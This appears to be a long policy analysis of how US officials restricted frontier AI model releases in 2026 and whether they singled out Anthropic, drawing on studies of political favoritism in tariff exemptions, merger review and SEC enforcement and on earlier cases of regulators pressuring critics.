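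It is less clear what they learned. Anthropic may have repaired the bypass, shown that it was harmless or only promised to cooperate. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that Lutnick's conditions "read as the price of getting back online", and that the politics behind the reversal remain unclear. "Alignment" with national interests is also vague enough to cover much more than cybersecurity. If officials had hoped that Anthropic would drop its two lawsuits over the designations, it did not do so.

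### OpenAI's limited launch

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a series of three models, the most powerful of which is Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presented the launch as a limited preview. About 20 companies got access, and the government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

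TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* traces the request for a staggered release to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models. It would approve customers case by case, using criteria it did not make public. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

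The hold therefore lasted at least 12 days. OpenAI received no export order that anyone has reported, so it had no formal decision to challenge. It called the limits a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases".

Officials were already examining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before they acted against Anthropic's Fable. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. Critics see OpenAI's agreement as a result of what had just happened to Anthropic. Fear of an export order could explain why OpenAI accepted the limits, but not why the government was reviewing the model.

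### A framework that only its participants have seen

The administration finished its framework at the end of July. On August 4 it went over the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and told them it would not make the framework public. A White House official had told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

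Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, which developers do not let others download, that have state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day government review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

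If several offices can each raise a concern, it takes more people to arrange a favor or a punishment, but a developer also has a harder time finding out who objected and why.

The exclusion of open models, which anyone can download, is odd on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, whereas a developer can switch off a closed one, as Anthropic did, so the case for checking open models before release is if anything stronger. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent advocate of open models, attended the August meetings. The chief executive had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The exclusion may reflect Nvidia's influence, or officials may have thought that open models were not yet capable enough to matter. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that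 the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

People in both parties criticized the secrecy. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw none "to hide how the program works". It also quoted Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who called the decision disappointing. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. Companies that had not been invited also complained. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that they would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

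The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had published reports on some of the models it examined. These reports were among the few official sources that outsiders could have used to compare different companies' models. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials told the center to pause them while the officials carried out the June order.

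### How other developers fared

The government could compare several developers. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let the Commerce unit test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google also gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

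Google's model could be a useful comparison because its name suggests that it was built for security work. But early access alone is little evidence of how officials treated the company. Judging that would require knowing how the model performed on the test that officials applied to Fable, how long they kept it and whether they asked Google to limit its customers. xAI's agreement to be tested is even weaker evidence of how officials treated xAI. Two detailed cases and part of a third are not enough to judge whether officials treated companies selectively. A fair judgment would have to include xAI's and Meta's models, and what all of these companies have released since August.

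The two detailed cases also differ in ways that have nothing to do with politics:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| Status when officials stepped in | Fable already on sale | Not yet released |
| What prompted them | A reported bypass of the safeguards | Concerns raised by two White House offices |
| First response | Refused to withdraw Fable | Agreed to limit the launch |
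| Means | Export order | Request |
| Time without general access | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to at least July 8 |

Anthropic suffered more than OpenAI, even though the two holds were similar in length, because recalling a product does more damage than postponing one. Customers have already built things on a recalled product, and Legion's product stopped working properly overnight. OpenAI's customers kept what they had while they waited for something better.

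### Singled out, or first in line

One explanation for these events is that officials who had been fighting Anthropic since February used Amazon's report to hurt the company. Another is that the administration had decided after April to control models with dangerous hacking skills, had no procedure, and improvised. In that case, Anthropic was just the first company to present a problem, OpenAI was the second, and the framework made what officials had done routine.

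Most of the usual signs of retaliation fit either explanation:

| Sign | If officials singled Anthropic out | If they were improvising for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Only Anthropic received an order | Only Anthropic had a reported bypass and refused to act on it |
| Timing | The order came in the middle of the Pentagon litigation | It came within days of Amazon's report and ten days after the executive order |
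| Officials' statements | Hegseth celebrated the order | Sacks promised to lift the controls after a fix |
| Procedure | A 90-minute ultimatum with no explanation | No procedure existed yet |
| Breadth | A worldwide shutdown over a bypass that Anthropic calls narrow | A blunt tool, which officials soon narrowed |

The most hostile statement came from Hegseth, who wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Lutnick signed the order, and the reports trace it to Jassy's call to Bessent. Hegseth's remark shows that a cabinet member was pleased, but he would have been pleased whatever the reason for the order.

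Jassy told Bessent that every laboratory's models worried him, but according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable skills. This is the best evidence that officials singled Anthropic out. If GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had demonstrated, officials who cared only about the danger should have wanted to know why it was still on sale.

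The events of June 26, however, suggest that the government was improvising rather than retaliating against Anthropic. That day it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and had OpenAI do much the same with GPT-5.6. Officials with a grudge against Anthropic had no need to restrict its main rival. They might have done so to look even-handed, but that would have worked against the administration's aim of keeping American companies ahead of China. The complaint also came from Anthropic's own investor rather than the Pentagon, which is more consistent with improvisation.

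Improvisation therefore seems to explain more of the record, though it does not explain the case of GPT-5.5. Both accounts could also be true. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, describes the government's methods as blunt, opaque and "vulnerable to politics and personality". Officials who make up a policy as they go have to decide whether to call a company or issue an order, and how long to keep listening to it. Hostility between officials and a company could easily have affected those decisions without being the reason for the policy.

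Another, simpler reason for the difference is that Anthropic refused and OpenAI agreed. In the Pentagon cases, too, it is hard to separate the effect of refusal from the effect of politics. Punishing a company for refusing to withdraw a model is not retaliation for speech, and it may be right if the model is dangerous. But if refusal can be punished, developers cannot safely treat a request as voluntary. It would help to see how the administration treats a company it is on good terms with when that company refuses a similar request.

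### What the withheld records could settle

Outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar cases the same way, because the test scores are classified and the public learns about decisions mostly from what companies choose to announce. Fair officials would also keep some of this material confidential, so the secrecy is not evidence of a bad motive.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that says it works to keep the United States from becoming more authoritarian, filed its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) with four agencies on August 7. It asked for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. The group cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies give to his political causes, and argued that the public could not tell whether donations affected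 the decisions. These points are a reason to examine the records, but they don't show that donations affected the decisions.

The group sued on September 1, and within two weeks the government had produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly". Later that month, the two sides agreed on a narrower request. But on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding everything it had found, The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

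The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index, which covers 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May 24, which the government cites as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated June 25 to September 17, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

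The messages on this list continue for more than two months after OpenAI's broad launch, so officials were still approving partners for other releases, or at least corresponding about them. This modestly supports the view that the June restrictions grew into a general policy. The government also says that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received. That suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve or reject them. Officials would then have less room to add companies friendly to them, but plenty of room to reject others.

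The government has a stronger case for withholding customer lists than for withholding the framework. Customer lists are commercially sensitive, and hackers would learn whom to attack from a published list of companies with early access. For the framework, the government invoked the exemption for classified information, although the June order calls for classifying only the benchmarking process and the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The government also invoked the exemption for internal deliberations, which normally covers advice given before a decision, not the policy adopted. But that exemption also covers presidential communications, which can remain confidential after a decision.

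Publishing the framework would show whether officials work from fixed criteria, but not whether they apply them equally. The most useful record for checking equal treatment would be a log of every model submitted, with the dates on which officials received it, asked for limits and lifted them. The log could leave out the test scores and the partners' names and still show whether one company's models regularly waited longer than another's. A judge or a congressional committee could then compare the scores in private.

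Assessing the June order requires different evidence. Amazon's report and the government's assessment of it would show how serious the bypass was, and the results of the same test on GPT-5.5 would show whether Fable was more dangerous than a model that stayed on sale. The messages between the Treasury, Commerce, the White House and the Pentagon in the day or so before Lutnick signed his letter would be the best evidence of motive, as Michael's memo was in the Pentagon case. Protect Democracy did not ask for any of these records, since its request concerned the framework and a related cybersecurity program. Legion's lawsuit challenged the June order directly, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the filing.

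## Statistical studies of political favoritism in other regulated industries

Officials have reviewed too few AI models for a statistical comparison of how friendly and unfriendly companies fared. Agencies in other fields have decided thousands of individual cases, and economists and legal scholars have studied whether a company's politics helped or hurt it. Most found an effect, but they disagree about its size and which officials cause it.

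### Tariff exemptions

When the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, it let importers apply for exemptions for individual products. The Office of the US Trade Representative alone decided the applications. It had announced three criteria: how much the tariff would harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

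*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions from publicly traded companies, of which the government approved 14.6%. It compares these decisions with donations from each company's political action committee (PAC), a fund that the company sponsors and its employees pay into. The donations date from the 2016 election cycle, two years before the tariffs. Share prices fell when the administration announced the tariffs, so investors had not expected them, and companies are very unlikely to have donated to escape them.

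A company that gave one standard deviation more to Republicans (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average) was 3.94 percentage points more likely to win an exemption. The same increase in donations to Democrats made a company 3.40 points less likely to win one. Starting from the average approval rate, the increase in Republican donations would bring approvals to about 19 per 100 applications, and the increase in Democratic donations would bring them to about 11.

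The announced criteria still mattered more than politics. The office almost never exempted products that were part of "Made in China 2025", the Chinese government's industrial plan. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending, it would have approved about 930 of the applications instead of 1,024. The net difference of 94 understates the distortion, because some companies gained exemptions through politics while others lost them.

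The main alternative explanation is that Republican and Democratic donors import different things. A manufacturer that needs Chinese parts might have a better case than a shop selling finished goods, and might also be more Republican. Fotak and colleagues therefore compared companies within the same industry and product category. In further tests, they accounted for the number of jobs at stake and excluded Republican states, which the administration might have wanted to protect from Chinese retaliation. The effects of donations remained, but the effect of lobbying spending did not always.

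The study also covers products for which several companies applied and received different answers. The results for these products are the hardest to explain without political favoritism, because the criteria mostly concern the product and not the applicant. But one company may have written a better application than another.

The program was a crude way to punish a particular company because each exemption covered every company that imported the product. An official who refused an opponent's request also hurt that opponent's competitors. Companies that donated to Trump's inauguration did no better than others, but companies that hired lobbyists with past or future jobs in his administration did better.

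The same administration ran another exemption program, for steel and aluminum. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 requests and found that neither donations nor lobbying affected the outcome. The Commerce Department, which made the decisions, published each request and invited public objections, and an inspector general oversaw its work. In 2026, the same department put export controls on Anthropic's models without inviting public comment.

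Fotak and colleagues had expected less favoritism in the metals program because of its openness and oversight. They may be right, but Commerce also approved almost 89% of the requests, so most companies didn't need political connections to get approval. An agency that refuses 85% of applicants has much more room to favor some over others.

### Merger review

The review of large mergers is more like pre-release review. The companies must notify the government and wait, normally for 30 days, while either the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission examines the deal. If the agency asks for more information, the wait grows by at least another 30 days. Because every merger above a certain size goes through this process, researchers can study the deals that officials allowed as well as the ones they obstructed.

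*Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) studied 1,013 mergers between American public companies from 1998 to 2010. It found that companies tended to get more favorable reviews if their headquarters were in the state or district of a member of the House or Senate judiciary committee, especially a senior member. These committees oversee the two agencies that review mergers, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and their members can threaten an agency's budget or call its leaders to hearings. The published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), reports the same general result.

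The effects appeared only in the 547 mergers most likely to reduce competition. If the buyer's representation on the committees was one standard deviation more senior, the merger was 12.1% more likely to get early clearance, and the review was about six days shorter (the average review took 139 days). If instead the company being bought had more senior representation, early clearance was 8.1% less likely, and the review took almost four days longer.

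Mehta and colleagues found that having a senior lawmaker represent the target company lengthened reviews of hostile bids by 13 days and shortened reviews of friendly ones by the same amount. Both effects help the target, since a company fighting a hostile takeover wants delay. Lawmakers worried about local jobs would have had reason to oppose both kinds of deal.

#### Separating favoritism from merit

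States with senior members on a judiciary committee may also have companies with better lawyers, or industries in which mergers do little harm, so simply comparing states could mislead. Mehta and colleagues therefore studied what happened when a lawmaker left a judiciary committee for reasons unrelated to any merger.

The study uses 25 of the 54 cases in which a lawmaker left a committee. In 23 of these, the lawmaker moved to another committee, and in the other two, the lawmaker died or fell ill. The study excludes lawmakers who lost an election, because a weak local economy can make a politician lose a seat and also change how regulators see a struggling local company.

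They then compared 252 mergers in the departing lawmakers' states and districts with 190 mergers of similar size, in similarly concentrated industries, whose buyers kept their representation. The comparison covered the two years before and the two years after each departure. The invented numbers below show how the calculation works.

| Average length of review | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
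| Buyer's lawmaker left the committee | 140 days | 158 days | +18 |
| Buyer's lawmaker stayed | 135 days | 141 days | +6 |
| Estimated effect of losing the lawmaker | | | +12 |

Reviews in the example became six days slower for everyone, perhaps because the agencies were short of staff. The remaining 12 days are the estimated effect of losing the lawmaker. A state's lasting advantages, such as good lawyers, cancel out because they were present both before and after the loss, so the five-day gap at the start does not bias the estimate.

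The method fails if something else changed in those states just as the lawmaker left. Mehta and colleagues found no sign of that, since the two groups had followed similar trends before the departures. They also found no advantage for companies whose lawmakers sat on any of ten other powerful committees, which have no authority over merger review.

In the real data, results got worse and reviews got longer after a senior member left, but the departure of a junior member had no detectable effect. For all departures together, the evidence that results got worse was weak, because chance alone could produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten.

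A researcher applying this test to AI review would need a developer whose political standing changed for reasons unrelated to its models. A change of president can cause such a shift, and scholars have used changes of president to study another agency.

### Securities enforcement

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets. Career staff investigate companies, and five commissioners, whom the president appoints, vote on whether to take formal action. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party.

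*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia 2014) found that companies with long-standing political ties through donations and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid smaller penalties when they did. According to the International Business Times, the sample consisted of companies that had corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006, which often leads the SEC to act. Giving $1 million more through a PAC over five years halved a company's chance of enforcement. That is a lot of money for a PAC, so the typical donor would have gained much less.

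Companies with good connections may also have good lawyers, or their mistakes may have been more innocent. Cause could also run the other way, since companies under investigation spend more on politics. Steel estimated in *Lobbying Against Enforcement* that an SEC investigation leads a politically active company to raise its lobbying by about 32%. Companies that lobby are involved in about half of SEC investigations, more than double their share of companies in general, and reverse causation could make those raw numbers look like persecution. But because it would make connected companies look worse treated than they are, it cannot explain why Correia found them better treated.

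#### Who is responsible for the bias

In *Partisan bias in securities enforcement*, Steel used changes of president to test whether the SEC treats a company differently when the company's party controls the agency. Steel found little bias in decisions to open investigations, which career staff could make without the commissioners' approval. But at the stage where commissioners vote, a typical increase in a company's political alignment with the agency cut its chance of enforcement by 19% to 23%. Industry, geography and differences between the parties' enforcement priorities did not seem to explain this effect.

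*Partisan Regulatory Actions* (Pandey, Shen and Wu, 2024) examined 1,568 investigations that the SEC opened between 2001 and 2015, and classified companies by their chief executives' personal political donations. In an average year, the SEC opened an investigation into 5.8% of companies. The rate was one percentage point higher for companies whose chief executives favored the party that did not control the commission. These companies were no more likely to face a public enforcement action, but those that faced one paid somewhat more on one of two measures.

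The two results on enforcement can both be right, because Pandey and colleagues' data end in 2015, while Steel relied mainly on the change from Obama to Trump. The results on investigations are harder to reconcile, because both cover the change from Bush to Obama. The studies may disagree partly because they measured companies' politics differently. When Pandey and colleagues used PAC donations instead of the chief executive's own, the effect disappeared. They argue that companies use PACs to buy access, so a chief executive's donations are a better sign of political belief. Their argument is sensible, but the result deserves some caution because it depends on the choice of measure.

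The apparent difference in bias between career staff and politically appointed commissioners may instead be a difference between administrations. Steel's finding of little bias comes from one change of president, and the finding of substantial bias comes mainly from another.

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether the extra investigations were justified. If staff require the same evidence before investigating any company, investigations of political opponents should lead to enforcement about as often as other investigations. Investigations of opponents led to enforcement less often, which suggests that staff had opened them on weaker grounds. These companies also did not misreport their accounts more often than others. Comparing enforcement rates can mislead if opponents' cases are more often borderline for some unrelated reason, but it comes closer to measuring unfairness than counting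 investigations does.

SEC staff review companies' published reports and send letters asking about possible problems. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that politically connected companies were more likely to get such a review, and that their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. Pandey and colleagues mention a later study that attributes this extra scrutiny to the SEC's practice, since 2004, of publishing the letters. Officials who know that outsiders will read a letter have a reason not to favor a connected company. Connected companies may also have had more problems to ask about.

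Agencies also differ in how partisan their leaders sound. Four scholars compared the language of financial regulators with that of members of Congress from 1920 to 2019, as described in WashU Olin Business School's *Study* (2023). They found that SEC commissioners had become more partisan than ever, while Federal Reserve governors had stayed largely neutral. The comparison covered speech rather than decisions, but it is a reason not to assume that every agency behaves like the SEC.

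### Evidence from the second Trump administration

The closest recent study also relies on donations, and donating to the other party is different from publicly opposing a president. In March 2025 the SEC moved the power to order investigations from its enforcement director to its commissioners, two Republicans and one Democrat. *The Market Value of Political Alignment* (Hafeez, Tosun and Eshraghi, 2026) examined how the shares of 766 companies responded.

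Over the next three days, companies with Republican-leaning chief executives beat the market by about 0.7% on average, or $139 million for a company of average size. Companies with Democratic-leaning chief executives lost about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from chance. Hafeez and colleagues conclude that investors expected the SEC to be lenient toward the president's allies but did not expect it to punish anyone else.

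News about tariffs also moved share prices that month, but the result held without the industries most exposed to it. The study's comparison with 2009 raises a bigger problem. That year, under President Obama, the SEC moved the same power in the other direction, from commissioners to staff. If investors thought that appointees favored the president's party, shares in Republican-leaning companies should have risen, but they fell.

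A simpler explanation for both years is that Republican-leaning companies may gain when investigations become harder to open and lose when they become easier, whoever is president. In 2025 the gains were larger for the Republican-leaning companies with a higher risk of misconduct, which is as consistent with general leniency as with favoritism. Share prices also reflect only what investors expected the SEC to do.

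In *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) counted 166 corporations against which federal agencies had canceled or frozen enforcement in the first year of Trump's second term. Public Citizen says 55 of these had ties to the administration, including 31 that had donated to Trump's inauguration or his White House ballroom.

Many large corporations have such ties, so the figure of a third does not by itself show that the ties helped. It would have to be compared with the share among corporations whose cases went ahead. If that share was also a third, the ties made no visible difference. If it was a tenth, they might have helped, and the next step would be to compare how serious the cases were.

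According to Bloomberg Law's *Canceled Federal Contract Work Falls Mostly on Blue Districts* (2025), districts with Democratic representatives accounted for $17.5 billion of the $21.1 billion in work affected by contract cancellations. The administration may have been punishing Democratic areas, or it may have cut the kinds of work it disliked, such as consulting or foreign aid, whose contractors often have offices in and around Democratic cities. A fair test would compare similar contracts in Democratic and Republican districts.

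Officials can prosecute the same share of friends and opponents and still show favoritism, if the friends committed worse offenses. Cases that officials never open are even harder to count. The SEC filed 506 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, the fewest in eight years, according to Brattle's *SEC Enforcement Activity for Fiscal Year 2025*. Researchers therefore have less to compare, and any favoritism may lie partly in the cases that the agency did not bring.

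### How well the results carry over to AI

These studies could detect favoritism because the agencies made many similar decisions. Suppose officials favored friendly AI developers as strongly as the trade office favored Republican donors, approving 19% of friendly developers' requests and 11% of critics'. A researcher would need about 365 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pace Neil Chilson counted, six new models in three months, collecting that many decisions would take about 30 years. Researchers could detect bias sooner only if it were much stronger. For example, a dozen decisions would be enough if officials cleared every friendly developer's model and held every critic's.

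A few large decisions also differ from thousands of small ones in how visible they are and who makes them. A tariff official could refuse an opponent without attracting notice, since the office refused most applicants anyway. A hold on a leading AI model makes the news, and officials have to defend it, which should discourage the weakest excuses. But cabinet members make the large decisions themselves, so personal grudges may matter more. Probably no one in the cabinet had a grudge against an importer of lawn-mower parts, whereas Hegseth had negotiated with Amodei in person.

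Most of the donors in the tariff study were not strong opponents of the administration. Three-quarters of the applications from donor companies came from companies that had given to both parties, and for the average such company, the gain from Republican donations outweighed the loss from Democratic ones. A developer that sues an administration or criticizes it in the press provokes it far more than these donors did. The Pentagon's memo on Anthropic suggests that officials respond to provocation.

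Public conflict with an administration could provoke a stronger reaction than donations do, but it also gives the company evidence it can use in court. Its effects are harder to study because a company in a public conflict, unlike a donor, has usually also refused the government something.

Finally, much of this research is about rewards rather than punishment. Mehta and colleagues, like Correia, show that regulators are more lenient with politically connected companies, and much of that influence runs through Congress instead of the president. Steel's comparison cannot separate rewards from punishment without a neutral group, because the SEC would produce the same gap by sparing its allies or by pursuing its opponents.

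Most applicants in the tariff study had no PAC, which gives it a comparison group and makes it the clearest evidence of punishment among these studies. It covers only one program under one president. In a 2025 summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers wrote that they were only then obtaining data on the few exemptions the Biden administration had handled.

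## Earlier and foreign cases of regulators used against critics

Individual disputes can show how an official puts pressure on a particular company and what makes the official stop, which averages over thousands of tariff or merger decisions cannot. American officials of both parties have been accused of using broadcast licenses, insurance law, security clearances and rural internet subsidies against their critics. In India, Missouri and China, officials have used their powers to influence what chatbots say about politics.

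### The Washington Post's television licenses

In the early 1970s, American television stations had to renew their licenses every three years. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided whether renewal served "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", and this phrase, from a 1934 statute, was broad enough to justify almost any decision. Anyone could apply for a station's license when it came up for renewal. In 1969 the commission had taken a Boston channel from a newspaper company and given it to a rival.

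The Washington Post's parent company owned stations in Jacksonville and Miami. On September 15, 1972, while the newspaper was investigating the Watergate break-in, the White House taping system recorded President Nixon telling aides that the Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" and bringing up its broadcast licenses. Within four months, rival groups had applied for both Florida licenses.

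Poynter's *A Rememberance of Courage* reports that Florida had about 30 television stations and that nobody challenged any except the Post's two. It adds that the challengers had close political ties to Nixon and his vice president, Spiro Agnew. If challengers had picked two of the 30 stations at random, the chance of both belonging to the Post would have been 1 in 435. But challengers prefer profitable stations in large cities, and the Jacksonville station's investigations had made it local enemies. Challenges were also becoming more common nationally, according to figures the White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973) compiled when it sent Congress a bill on license renewals that March.

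The tape is very good evidence that Nixon hoped the licenses would cause the Post trouble, but it does not show that anyone in the White House recruited the challengers. White House staff were certainly familiar with the idea of using regulators against the press. In a memo to Nixon's chief of staff, "The Shot-gun versus the Rifle", the aide Jeb Magruder recommended using the FCC, antitrust lawyers and the tax authorities against unfriendly news organizations. The broadcasting survey *Moments of Truth* (1975) reprints the memo.

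The FCC never took either license away, and no commissioner voted for the challengers. Katharine Graham, the Post's publisher, wrote in her memoir that defending the licenses took two and a half years and cost more than a million dollars, and that the company's share price fell by roughly half.

Democrats had used broadcasting rules in a similar way in the 1960s. The FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to air opposing views on controversial issues. Friendly (1975) recounts in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* that people working for the Democratic Party demanded free reply time to make right-wing radio programs too costly to carry. William Ray, who ran the FCC's complaints division for 17 years, reviewed the agency's licensing and disciplinary decisions in *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* (1990) and found that politics had swayed them under both parties.

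### New York's insurers and the National Rifle Association

An official can also punish a critic by pressuring the companies that serve it. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, under Governor Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat. She could open investigations, bring civil charges, settle cases and refer companies for prosecution.

In 2017 the New York Department of Financial Services, led by Maria Vullo, began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. The policy covered people who had intentionally shot someone, even if the shooting went beyond lawful self-defense. Such coverage was probably illegal in New York, and the NRA was also promoting the policy without the required license.

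After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The NRA alleges that she offered to have her department overlook violations in policies unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent letters encouraging all the banks and insurers she regulated to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. That phrase gave her wide discretion, because any unpopular customer can harm a bank's reputation.

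Lloyd's, Chubb and Lockton admitted breaking the law, paid millions of dollars in fines, and agreed to stop offering NRA-endorsed insurance programs, including lawful ones. The NRA sued.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", so a regulator may not coerce a private party into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. She took the rule from a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that had pressured distributors not to carry certain books, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*.

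To win, the speaker must show that the official's conduct, taken in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider how much power the official had, what she said and how the company reacted. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. The official is not excused because the company broke the law, since she may have enforced the law only against companies that dealt with the speaker. She may still criticize the speaker and try to persuade others to shun it.

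The rule matters for AI developers because they depend on other companies for computing power, money and customers. Under it, an official could not lawfully threaten a developer's cloud provider to make the developer withdraw a public statement. Hegseth put the same kind of pressure on Anthropic's partners when he tried to forbid military contractors to do any business with the company.

The NRA got little from its victory. The justices had assumed that its allegations were true, as courts do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case, and The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) predicted that the NRA would have to support them with evidence at trial. No trial took place, because in July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials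 from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The judges agreed that the general rule against coercion was well established in 2018, but found it was not well established that the rule covered pressure on insurers, whose business is not itself speech.

The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. After almost eight years, no court had decided whether Vullo made the offer. Her letters prove that she wanted companies to reconsider their ties to the NRA, and the rest of the case against her is plausible but untested. She also has a serious defense, because she was enforcing insurance law against companies that admitted breaking it.

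A state regulator who did what Vullo did would have a harder time claiming immunity today. A federal official would face less risk of personal liability, because the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot sue individual federal officials for damages over retaliation for speech unless Congress allows it. A developer could still ask a judge to order the official to stop the pressure.

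### The 2025 orders against law firms

In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against five large law firms. He used powers that give a president wide discretion, including powers over security clearances, access to federal buildings, and government hiring and contracts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) sets out the sequence in its WilmerHale opinion. Trump began with Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Eight days later he issued a nearly identical order against Paul Weiss, partly because one of its former partners had joined the Manhattan district attorney's office. Paul Weiss settled, and Trump withdrew that order.

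The order against Perkins Coie threatened both the firm's business and its clients'. It directed agencies to make contractors disclose any dealings with the firm, and all 15 of the firm's largest clients, which provided almost a quarter of its revenue, held federal contracts or subcontracts. Perkins Coie sued on March 11. Judge Beryl Howell blocked much of the order the next day and struck it down on May 2. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Howell, 2025), she found that Trump had retaliated against the firm for its clients and its speech. She described his approach as "Let's kill the lawyers I don't like" and relied on Vullo in her ruling.

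The government had grievances against Perkins Coie, which had hired the research firm behind a discredited dossier about Trump and Russia. The law firm had also adopted a rule that women, minorities and some other groups should make up at least 30% of the candidates for leadership jobs, which officials could reasonably want to investigate as discrimination. But the lawyers who hired the researchers had left at least three years earlier. None of the roughly 24 employees with clearances had worked on the matter, and some were military reservists or veterans. Taking away their clearances would not have protected any secrets from the people Trump was angry with.

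By the end of June 2025, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey had each won permanent court orders from different judges. President George W. Bush had appointed two of the four judges, so party loyalty doesn't explain the results. One of those two, Judge John Bates, wrote in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) that the executive order against Jenner "makes no bones about why it chose its target". In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the government from revoking the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer who often represents people in disputes with federal agencies.

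On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the appeals court that it was dropping its appeals in the four cases over the orders, but it changed its mind by the next morning, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Trump administration reverses course on law firms, vowing to appeal*. In its brief, the department argues that courts cannot interfere with a president's instructions to investigate unlawful racial discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. It has also argued that the lower courts' rulings violate Trump's own right to speak, The Texas Lawbook reports.

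The government's best argument rests on a 1988 Supreme Court ruling that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that courts should generally leave clearance decisions to the executive branch. At the hearing on May 14, 2026, the government's lawyer said a president could revoke a clearance because its holder had refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power in BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

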